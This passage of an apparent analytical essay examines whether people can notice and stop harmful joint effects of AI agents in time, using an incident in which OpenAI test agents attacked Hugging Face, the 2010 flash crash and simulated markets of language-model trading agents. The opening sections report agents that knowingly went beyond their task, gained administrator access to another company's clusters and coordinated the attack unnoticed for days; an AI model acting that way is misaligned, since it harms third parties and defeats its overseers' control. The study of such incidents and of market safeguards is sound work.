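Whether that was fast enough depends on what Hugging Face needed to prevent. According to noze, the agents had gained administrator access to several of its internal clusters, or groups of linked servers, by 22:43 on 11 July. That was about 18 hours after the first access, so Hugging Face was some 40 hours too late to prevent it. But its investigation found no harm to customers' data or to the models and datasets it publishes, so it responded in time if the aim was to protect those.

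It is less clear how much of those 58 hours Hugging Face took to notice the attack and how much it took to stop it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. But Hugging Face wrote in its own disclosure on the Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Several of its security tools had produced warnings, but nobody had connected them in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

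#### How much of the delay was necessary

These delays support a weaker claim than premise 4 may seem to make. OpenAI could have avoided much of its eleven-day delay, because it ran the test without the monitoring it uses in its public products, which it believes would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Even if better monitoring had eliminated the time it took to notice, five and a half hours would still have passed between the alert and the first action. That interval is a better guide to how quickly a capable team can respond to something it hasn't prepared for, though it is a single case, and a team with a rehearsed plan might take minutes.

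Most of the timing evidence also comes from OpenAI. The company hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to help validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the attack, which was outside their scope. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, relays a Reuters report that agrees on the main point, that OpenAI's employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

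The agents in this incident went beyond their task, so it is not a case of agents following their instructions and causing harm only in combination. Wijk and colleagues found reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. OpenAI had lost control of individual agents as well as of the group. The agents also worked together on purpose, dividing up jobs and sharing results, whereas the trading agents only reacted to a price. The incident is still useful as a measurement of how long people took to notice and respond. OpenAI would probably have had fewer alarms if every agent had stayed within its instructions and only their combined effect had been harmful.

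Delay can also build up after detection, even with a single agent. Suppose an agent gains access to a government portal without permission on 18 June. The company that runs it finds out on 1 August and tells the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. The last 40 days, nearly half of the total, came after the company knew, so better detection would not have shortened them.

### The legal duty to oversee

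Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to design the AI systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor its operation, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

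Article 14 of the EU AI Act assumes that someone can notice a problem and step in while it still matters. It ties oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, but sets no maximum response time. A stop button lets its owner step in but doesn't help them notice the problem, so they could still learn of it eleven days later.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They also note that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, so Article 14 won't cover all of them. The EU approved a delay in June 2026, so the obligations for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

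Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that rules written for individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people deploy agents. Aggregate effects are a clear example. Even if the law treated all four hundred trading agents as high-risk, and each had an attentive overseer with a working stop button, Article 14 would not require any overseer to monitor the total number of shares on sale, or empower any of them to stop the other agents.

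## How interaction makes a joint effect fast

According to premise 5, interaction between machines can leave people less time than they need to respond. OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to act on an alert, so an effect that grew to full size in an afternoon would have been too fast for them. The best records of faster effects come from financial markets, where programs have traded with each other for decades and exchanges log every trade. Most of these programs follow far simpler rules than an AI agent does. But *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines, points out that even simple programs can produce outcomes nobody intended when they are numerous and depend on one another.

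### Where the speed comes from

*Feedback* occurs when one agent's output is another's input and the effect eventually comes back round. Suppose several thousand cafés have purchasing agents with instructions to buy extra coffee whenever the wholesaler's stock looks low. One morning four of them buy extra. The stock falls, six more agents see the lower figure and buy, and then nine more. If each round of purchases is *g* times as large as the one before, and a round lasts a time *τ*, then

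doubling time = τ × ln 2 / ln g

Here *g* is 1.5, so the purchases double every 1.7 rounds. If the café owners approve each purchase and a round takes five minutes, the purchases grow from 4 a round to 200 a round in 48 minutes. If the agents buy without asking and a round takes two seconds, the same growth takes 19 seconds.

When *g* is below 1, the effect dies away. If each purchase sets off half a purchase on average, the first four purchases lead to four more in total, and then the buying stops. Researchers call *g* the branching ratio and can estimate it from market data. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) does so for price changes in US stock futures from 1998 to 2010.

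The difference between 48 minutes and 19 seconds comes entirely from removing the human steps between one action and the next. Suppose each purchase needs approval from a manager and then from an accountant, who take five minutes each. Automating the accountant's approval halves the length of a round. Automating the manager's as well makes the round 150 times shorter. A business that removes its human checks one at a time may therefore see modest gains in speed until it removes the last one, which makes the most difference. It also loses a manager who might have questioned why she was buying so much coffee.

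In *synchrony*, the agents act at the same moment, so the joint effect doesn't need rounds. The agents may share a model: a thousand booking agents that run on the same AI may all choose the same flight. They may also share a signal, such as an airline's announcement of a cancellation, or a clock, if they all check prices at nine. Independent choices mostly cancel out. If ten thousand agents each buy or sell one share at random, the typical imbalance between buying and selling is about 100 shares, the square root of their number, but it is 10,000 if they all follow the same signal.

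*Contagion* spreads an effect to agents that had no part in it before. Suppose a coding agent publishes a faulty repair and three other agents copy it within a minute. If each copy is in turn copied by three more agents within the next minute, over a thousand programs will contain the fault after six minutes.

Contagion can also spread between agents that have no dealings with each other. In August 2007, one or more large investment funds that traded by mathematical rules had to sell shares quickly to cut their borrowing. Their sales lowered the value of similar holdings at other funds, so losses spread among firms with no formal connection. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, treat the episode as a precedent for AI trading agents that learn from the same public data.

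### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A *flash crash* is a steep fall in market prices that mostly reverses within minutes or an hour. The one on 6 May 2010 began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities. Most of the times below come from *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), MarketWatch's edited version of the report's summary.

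| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | After bad news about European debt, the Dow Jones index is down about 2.5%. Offers to buy E-minis have shrunk by 55% since the morning, to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. |
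| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7%. Offers to buy shrink to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in the E-mini. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| After 2:45 | Buyers disappear from the market for many individual shares. Some trades go through at a penny and others at $100,000. |
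| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling while prices are rising. |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at ordinary prices. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop. |
| After the close | Exchanges and FINRA, which oversees brokers, agree to cancel the most extreme trades. |

The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold faster when volume rose, and its sales added to the volume. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) blames this loop for the crash. The program could not have sustained the loop by itself, because each contract it sold would prompt the sale of only 0.09 more a minute later. To keep the loop going, each contract would have had to change hands more than eleven times within the minute. High-frequency traders were passing contracts around fast enough to make that conceivable. In the 14 seconds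 before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

The selling spread from futures to shares through firms that profit from price differences between the two. These firms bought the cheaper E-mini futures and sold an equivalent amount of shares, which pushed share prices down too.

Many other firms had set their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far, so that staff could check for errors. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many stopped at once, people selling individual shares found almost no buyers. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could keep up with only a few shares. The orders that went through at a penny were matched with placeholder offers that firms had posted to satisfy a rule and did not expect anyone to accept.

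#### Who could have stopped it

The mutual fund company had the best opportunity to intervene, because 13 minutes passed between the start of its program and the lowest price, and it could have changed its instructions at any point. By 2:45, investors reducing their holdings had sold over 80,000 contracts, about 35,000 of them through the program, and investors buying to hold had bought about 50,000. If everyone else had done the same without the program, there would have been slightly more buying than selling.

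The program alone was not enough to cause a crash, however. The same company had earlier sold the first 75,000 contracts of another large order over more than five hours, using both people and programs that took the price into account. On 6 May, the program never stopped selling, yet prices rose after the low because the buyers who had left came back. During that rise, the program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before.

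Thousands of ordinary investors also had standing instructions to sell if the price dropped below a set level. They could have cancelled those instructions, but only if they were watching.

The exchange's software started the five-second pause automatically. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), it does this when the next sales would set off enough of these standing instructions to move the E-mini more than six index points, or about half a percent. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders can place, change and withdraw orders during a pause, but no trades take place until an auction sets a new opening price. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, but too short for a person to investigate a crash or ring a colleague. Buyers returned during the pause, which suggests that it helped,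 but nobody can rule out from a single event that the price would have turned anyway.

A pause in one place can also push selling elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of its shares that afternoon. Some people told the regulators that this had calmed the market, while others said it had sent orders to exchanges with fewer buyers.

Whether people had time to prevent the crash depends on who they were. If the effect became detectable at 2:41 and the limit was a 5% fall, they had about four and a half minutes. One attentive manager at the mutual fund company could have acted in that time, but hundreds of firms with no agreed plan could not have worked out what was happening and decided together to keep buying. The regulators took 12 days to publish preliminary findings and almost five months to publish a full account.

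The cancellations came after the market closed and covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Investors whose shares had sold at half their 2:40 price did not have those sales cancelled.

#### Whether fast traders caused the fall

The regulators concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the fall, and so did Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade over four days, with an identifier for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 of the accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and to sell as it fell, and they did the same during the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed an order for 75,000.

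The regulators still thought that these traders had made the fall worse, by selling contracts they had just bought and then passing others rapidly among themselves. Nanex, a company that sells market data, instead blamed floods of price quotes and delays in the data feeds, though the regulators did not think the delays were a primary cause. Nanex also argued that the mutual fund company's program had mostly waited for buyers to come to it, and had done most of its selling after the low. The official figures support Nanex on the timing, since more than half of the contracts remained unsold at 2:45. Its claim about waiting is weaker, because a study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half of the program's sell orders were to sell at once at whatever price was available.

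The high-frequency traders may have contributed to the crash even though they behaved as usual. Selling when the price falls does little harm on a day with plenty of buyers, but much more when the buyers have left. Aldridge and Krawciw take the traders' unchanged behaviour as evidence that automated systems can destabilise a market together even when each works as designed. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulated a market both with fast traders and with only slow ones. Flash crashes occurred only when the fast traders were present. That result depends on the rules of the simulation, but it shows that fast traders can be necessary for a crash without starting it.

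They probably amplified the fall on 6 May. The 2,000 contracts they sold between 2:41 and 2:44 were few compared with the gap of 30,000 between sellers and buyers, but they sold when there were hardly any buyers. Whether they caused the fall or amplified it doesn't matter much for premise 5, because either way the last and steepest part came from traders reacting to each other within seconds.

### Price jumps too brief to notice

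Some price movements are over before a person could notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argue that markets enter an "all-machine phase" at timescales below about a second, where people can no longer intervene. An earlier version of their study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, or roughly a dozen each trading day. In a crash, the price fell at least ten times without rising and lost more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds, and a spike was the reverse. For comparison, a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

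Johnson and colleagues explain these events by crowding. In their model, *N* agents watch recent price movements, and each uses whichever of its strategies has worked best lately. There are 2^(m+1) possible strategies, where *m* is the number of past movements the agents consider. A program that has to act within milliseconds can consider only a few, so there are few strategies and many agents end up using the same one without anyone arranging it. The typical price swing then grows in proportion to *N*. When there are more strategies than agents, it grows only with the square root of *N*. For a thousand agents, the model's formulas give swings of between 144 and 204 units with 16 strategies, and of about 30 units with 8,192.

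The data fit this model in some ways. Events lasting 0.1 to 0.2 seconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 0.9 to 1 second. But the data did not identify the traders, so Johnson and colleagues could not check whether many agents had used the same strategy.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame market rules instead. US rules generally require a trade to take place at the best price on any exchange. But a trader can use an *intermarket sweep order* to trade immediately on one exchange if she also sends orders to take the best offers displayed on the others. The rules protect only the best offer on each exchange, so a large sweep order can use up worse and worse offers on one exchange while better ones remain elsewhere. On 7 October 2008, the share price of the bank Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in under 0.4 seconds and then immediately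 recovered. All but the first of the 58 trades in the fall came from sweep orders.

Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four months and traced 3,488 of them, or 68%, to sweep orders. They could not classify another 28%. They chose unusually turbulent months, so the proportions may have differed at other times.

In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) offer a third explanation. They conclude that many of these events happen when traders withdraw their offers and an ordinary order falls into the brief gap left behind. This explanation applies whether the traders are people or programs. Among 100 heavily traded shares, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 events came from one airline's shares on a single day. The largest price jumps tended to involve small amounts of trading, and the difference between buying and selling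 prices had usually begun to widen beforehand. They also see little sign of traders reacting to each other, since most events were short and isolated.

Premise 5 requires effects that are fast *because* agents interact. If a single sweep order or badly timed sale can move a price by 1% in half a second, the movement is fast but hardly an aggregate effect. The brief price jumps are certainly too fast for people to respond to, but it is uncertain how many arise from interaction, and few investors would mind a 1% drop in one share. The evidence of interaction is much better for 6 May 2010, but people had minutes to respond that day.

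### One firm's machine and one bank's customers

A failure can be fast and costly without any aggregate effect. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, installed new software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. When trading opened on 1 August, an obsolete function on that server kept sending orders without registering that other traders had already filled them. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Its staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which brought the old function back on those as well.

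This was a failure of individual control, because Knight's system was not doing what Knight wanted. Knight could have ended the problem by switching off its own system, without persuading anyone else, but it still took 45 minutes to do so.

When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, by contrast, its customers fully controlled their own accounts. On 8 March, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a bond sale and a plan to raise money. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. By the following morning they had asked to withdraw another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank. Washington Mutual's customers took ten days to withdraw less than $17 billion before that bank failed in 2008.

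People made these decisions, so a fast aggregate effect doesn't require AI. All four mechanisms were present. Each withdrawal weakened the bank and gave the remaining customers more reason to leave. Many customers were start-ups with the same investors, who gave them the same advice, and most of the money was above the deposit insurance limit. Founders passed warnings to one another by text message. Customers could also move their money from a phone or computer, without queuing or waiting for a bank clerk.

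The run stopped overnight because people slept and banks closed. That gave regulators a few hours to prepare, and the weekend gave them two more days to arrange a guarantee for depositors. If customers had used AI agents with permission to move their money, and payment systems had stayed open, much of the second day's demand for withdrawals might have arrived during the first night.

### Agents that negotiate, buy and write software

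Feedback can arise wherever agents act on each other's results, but outside finance a slower process often limits the speed of each round. Agents that negotiate rents might treat every newly agreed rent as a reason to ask for more, but each round has to wait for tenants to move. The cafés' agents can order a year's supply of coffee in seconds, but the lorries take days to load, so the owners still have time to cancel. Agents can make promises and payments at market speed much more readily than they can move physical goods.

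This also applies to software, because copying a program takes almost no time. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries on a message board. Agents that share only public code could spread a mistake in a similar way without exchanging messages, if no person reviews the code before it goes into use.

Synchrony may be stronger among AI delegates than among trading programs. A trading firm has a reason to be different, since a strategy earns less when everyone uses it, but a café owner has no reason to avoid the AI model that the café next door uses. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe machines as generally more predictable and persistent than people, and less open to influence. But the programs they reviewed were mostly simpler than language-model agents, which may respond to the same news in different ways. Researchers have begun to use simulated markets to test whether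 they do.

Joint effects are faster in markets because, unusually, every participant sees the same price at the same moment and firms will pay a lot to react to it sooner. But markets also have buyers who profit from stepping in when a price has fallen too far, an exchange that can pause everyone with one command, and a complete record that lets officials cancel trades the same evening. Nobody can pause all the purchasing agents in a country for five seconds, or cancel their contracts overnight. A joint effect among them would probably build more slowly than the crash of 2010, but it would be harder to stop.

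## Tests with AI agents in simulated markets

Researchers can test whether AI agents respond alike by giving several language models the same news and recording what each one does. They can then simulate a market in which many agents trade the way those models did. Wang and Saxena (2026) did both in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, after reviewing 15 published designs for AI trading agents. Fourteen of the designs use news and twelve run on the same family of models, so one false story could mislead most of them at once.

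### What three models did with the same shares

The models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each received 108 descriptions of a market, three times each, and had to answer with one order to buy, sell or hold. Each description gave recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, either just bought or down 3%. The price had changed by between −6% and +6% in five minutes. Half of the descriptions also included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

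DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw this headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. DeepSeek and Luna also sold in most cases when Wang and Saxena replaced the report with a profit warning or the chief executive's resignation.

The models differed more when there was no news and only the price moved. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its shares were already at a loss. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money on them.

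Wang and Saxena also replayed four real hoaxes. One was a fake press release that cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold all their shares every time they were given a version of it. Another was a false tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013. Luna nearly always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when "the President" replaced his name. The original tweet was probably in Gemini's training data, so a test on famous hoaxes can make a model look more careful than it would be with a new one.

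### A market with up to 800 agents

The simulated market covered one hour of trading in a single stock, in one-second steps. Each share was always worth $100. Some traders knew this and, whenever the price was lower, bought 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Every sale lowered the price, and lowered it more when the price had recently been unstable.

Between 0 and 800 AI agents traded in this market, each looking after 300 shares for one investor. Each agent made a decision every 240 seconds, with staggered starting times. Wang and Saxena chose 240 seconds because TradingAgents, the most widely used of the published designs, took at least that long when they timed it. The simulation drew each decision from the probabilities they had measured. As a check, they let Luna make the decisions live after the headline, and the market crashed about as often.

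One of three shocks arrived ten minutes into the hour. The largest was designed to resemble the crash of 2010. The table gives the deepest fall in price, averaged over 50 runs.

| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
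| Someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After the false headline, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it crashed in every run, whichever model the agents followed. A market can therefore look safe as agents are added, then become unsafe after a fairly small further increase.

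The headline caused a crash because the agents sold at the same time. Luna's agents caused this crash as reliably as the others, although they ignored the price and so could not react to each other's sales. The other two shocks involved feedback, because DeepSeek's agents sold in response to the falling price. With 300 of these agents, the sale of 120,000 shares led to a crash in 94% of runs, even though there was no false news and no agent disobeyed.

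The number of agents needed to crash the price depends on how many other buyers there are. This market resembles the market for a thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents for the price to crash after the headline in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that Robinhood, an American broker, reported in September 2026, though those accounts don't all hold the same share or use the same model.

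### How speed and synchrony contribute

Four minutes is very slow for a trading program, but four hundred slow agents still crashed the market. The settings of the simulation explain why. If someone sells steadily, the price falls until the informed traders buy as fast as that person sells. Since they buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of the fall,

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

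Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, which lowers the price by $2.50, close to the 2.6% fall in the table. The 400 agents also held 120,000 shares in total, but after the headline they sold almost all of them in about four minutes. That rate, about 470 shares a second, lowers the price by nearly $6. The average deepest fall was larger still, at 9.6%, because the agents sold in orders of 300 shares, some of which arrived close together when the market was already unstable.

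Agents that decided more often deepened the shock further. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 120 seconds, they deepened the largest shock to 24.6% instead of 17.3%. When they decided every 60 seconds, they deepened it to 35.9%, because they sold earlier in the fall and the informed traders had less time to buy between rounds of sales.

Spreading the orders out made crashes less common. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs. Synchrony therefore matters as well as speed, although this comparison doesn't fully separate the two because the average cycle also rose from 240 to 330 seconds. In a cleaner test, they kept the cycle at 240 seconds but had each agent split its sale into four smaller orders. Two hundred agents then never crashed the market, though they had in about nine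 out of ten runs with single orders.

Both remedies raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not eliminate crashes. Six hundred agents with different cycles still crashed the market in 97% of runs, and 400 agents that split their orders crashed it in every run.

### Whether the investors could have stopped it

The simulation has no investors who notice a fall and revise their instructions, so it gives a figure for available time but not for response time. Whether people could have stepped in has to be inferred, because Wang and Saxena did not test it.

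In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, while the agents were still deciding. It then fell to about $91 over roughly the next four minutes as their orders arrived. An investor who watched the price had less than four minutes to act before it finished falling, and one who saw the headline and guessed what the agents would do had at most eight.

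Suppose the investors take half an hour on average to notice and stop their agents, with times that vary as in the earlier example of people withdrawing orders. After eight minutes, 23% of them have acted. About 306 of the 400 agents are still running, and 300 were enough to crash the market in every run. Even a much quicker group might fail to prevent a crash. In one variation, the headline reached only half of the agents, much as if half of the investors had stopped theirs in time, and the market still crashed in every run. Getting down to 100 agents would take 42 minutes, because three-quarters of the investors would have to act.

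An investor who stopped only her own agent would still have benefited, because the agents in that kind of run sold 63% of their investors' shares at least 5% below their value, and the price recovered within minutes.

Within the limits of a toy market, this is good evidence for premise 5. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because anyone who had asked the models the same questions beforehand could have predicted that a false headline would make them all sell. A further test was more surprising. Wang and Saxena added a sentence to the instructions that made each investor one of five types, such as a cautious retiree or a "momentum trader", who follows recent price movements. This variety made the headline less dangerous, and 200 DeepSeek agents now crashed the market in only 4% of runs. But it made Luna's agents more dangerous, because those acting for momentum traders sold as the price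 fell. Four hundred Luna agents now turned the sale of 120,000 shares into a crash every time, which they had never done under the standard instructions, so someone who had tested Luna with only those instructions would have missed the danger.

The simulation has one share with a fixed value, and some buyers always know that value, whereas in 2010 many buyers left. The agents have no memory and don't research a story before acting on it. The headline scenario also needs someone to plant a false story, although the other two don't. These simplifications make the exact numbers a poor guide to any real market. The mechanism is more robust, since 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the largest shock by at least 3.5 percentage points in all 15 variations of the settings.

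### What the controls did

Wang and Saxena then added controls that act without waiting for a person or a language model. They modelled the trading pause that US exchanges apply to shares in large companies. It starts when a share's price has spent 15 seconds at the edge of a band set 5% either side of its average over the previous five minutes. The pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the false headline, because the agents' sales arrived over four minutes and the average, and so the band, fell with the price. In the largest shock, trading paused twice per run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

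An order freeze worked much better. It blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after the price fell by more than three times its normal variation within a minute. With 400 agents, the freeze reduced the average deepest fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%, and the agents no longer deepened either of the other shocks. It worked because the first few sales triggered it before most of the orders had arrived.

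Wang and Saxena also tried fixed limits outside the model, which capped each agent's holding and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. The limits almost entirely prevented agents from amplifying the two large sales. They were less reliable in the runs with the headline, where agents sold before losing anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed. No run crashed when the freeze and the limits were used together.

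The result depended heavily on what an agent did when it reached its loss limit. When Wang and Saxena replaced "stop trading at a 3% loss" with "sell at a 3% loss", a standing instruction called a *stop-loss*, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales set off the next, as it did for the four hundred investors at lunch. The order freeze didn't help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

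Requiring a second source before an agent acted on a headline prevented the crash caused by the headline, but had no effect on agents that reacted to prices. The check also had to work for nearly all the agents. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

A drawback of the freeze was that ordinary trading sometimes set it off. In an hour without a shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents. However, it did not trap investors in a falling share. When the share really lost 8% of its value, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value. With the freeze and limits, the price ended within 0.1% of that value.

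### When more AI agents make prices better

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can also steady a market. In the paper's 100-round simulations, language-model agents replaced some or all of a group of traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. Each agent received an estimate of this value, and the more agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value.

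The benefit disappeared when all the agents read the same false commentary. In every round, eight comments claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. With only AI agents in the market, the average gap between price and value was then five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The agents were partly following the instruction to use a lower estimate.

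Ross and colleagues' good result differs from that of Wang and Saxena, whose DeepSeek agents made a fall worse even without false information. The most likely explanation is that Ross and colleagues told their agents roughly what the share was worth. An agent that knows a share is worth $100 has a reason to buy it at $91. Wang and Saxena's agents saw only recent prices and their own losses, so they could take a fall as a reason to sell.

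Ross and colleagues also measured how alike different models are. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value explained. What remained was often similar from one model to another. If *N* agents' remaining trades each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second doesn't. The estimated variance was 0.021 for a single model, and no number of agents could bring the estimated variance of the average below 0.010.

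More capable models behaved more alike, whether or not the same company had built them, with no significant difference between the two cases. Using several suppliers would therefore do little to restore variety. But the finding rests on 21 pairs from only seven models, so one unusual model could affect several pairs. Wang and Saxena's results support the finding only in part. When their agents used a mixture of the three models, the false headline was as dangerous as before, but the largest shock was 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because Luna didn't sell when prices fell. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues on theoretical grounds that the risk to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern them.

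### Bubbles that build up without any hurry

Some harmful joint effects don't depend on speed. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) put 20 agents using the same model into a market with 20 rounds of trading. Each round, a share paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14. A buyout at the end kept this value constant.

Averaged across all the models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later came back down, as it often does when people play the same game. But the models differed widely, and a company's name is a poor guide to how its models will behave together. The price was typically almost 11 units away from the true value with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 0.2 away with the later Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at 14, although a later DeepSeek model amplified price falls more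 than any other model in Wang and Saxena's market.

In other markets, Ouyang and Sui combined 12 agents using one model with 12 using another. The calmer model often reduced the bubble that the other produced, but some mixed markets were about as bad as markets with only the worse model.

They also had another AI model score the notes that agents wrote before trading. During bubbles, agents more often wrote that the share was overpriced and that they planned to sell it to someone else later. If those notes reflect how the agents chose their trades, the bubbles did not arise simply because agents misjudged the share's value. Instructions to focus on the share's value made bubbles smaller, and instructions to follow trends made them larger.

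Each round in this market collected everyone's orders and then set a single price, so no agent could gain by being faster than another. A person reading the prices between rounds could have taken as long as she liked to step in. Bubbles formed anyway, because an agent that expected the price to keep rising had a reason to buy. Several of the models date from 2024, so the results are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how current ones behave.

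### Shared resources and supply chains

Outside finance, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied small groups of agents that competed for a shared resource, as electric cars compete for charging points. Each agent had to decide whether to try to use the resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. When the resource was plentiful, the agents hardly ever overloaded it. Conditions also affected the outcome in Wang and Saxena's market. When they doubled the number of informed buyers, 200 agents no longer crashed the market after the false headline.

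Other researchers have used the *Beer Game*, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock from the next. Deliveries take time, so each player acts on old information. A small change in what customers buy can cause large swings in the factory's orders, which economists call the *bullwhip effect*. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that language-model agents produce this effect too, partly because they look only a short way ahead. They coordinated much better when they shared information.

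*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) points to another source of swings. Agents may order different amounts on different occasions even when demand and stock are the same. In Wang and Saxena's market, the trouble came from agents that were too consistent, since they all sold on the same headline. Random differences mostly cancel out when hundreds of agents trade side by side, but in a supply chain the next firm treats one agent's erratic order as real demand and may pass on a larger one. A round of the Beer Game traditionally represents a week, so managers would have days to question a strange order, if they could tell it from a real change in customer demand.

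## Fast effects that can be undone and slow effects that cannot

A share price that collapses in eight minutes may recover within the hour, while a much slower change may leave people permanently worse off. The timescale condition, as stated so far, does not account for this difference, because available time ends when the effect crosses the principals' limit, whether or not they could repair the damage afterwards. If they can repair it easily, they may fail the condition and still get the outcome they want, so the condition is not strictly necessary for collective control. It isn't sufficient either, since principals also need agreement and leverage.

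Speed and reversibility vary independently, and each combination has its own example:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Trades at absurd prices in the crash of 2010 | Escalation between two states' automated forces |
| **Slow** | Higher petrol margins in Germany | Gradual loss of human influence |

### Late, but early enough

After the crash of 6 May 2010, exchanges agreed the same evening to cancel the most extreme trades. An investor whose shares had sold for a penny got them back, so a correction hours later was soon enough for her.

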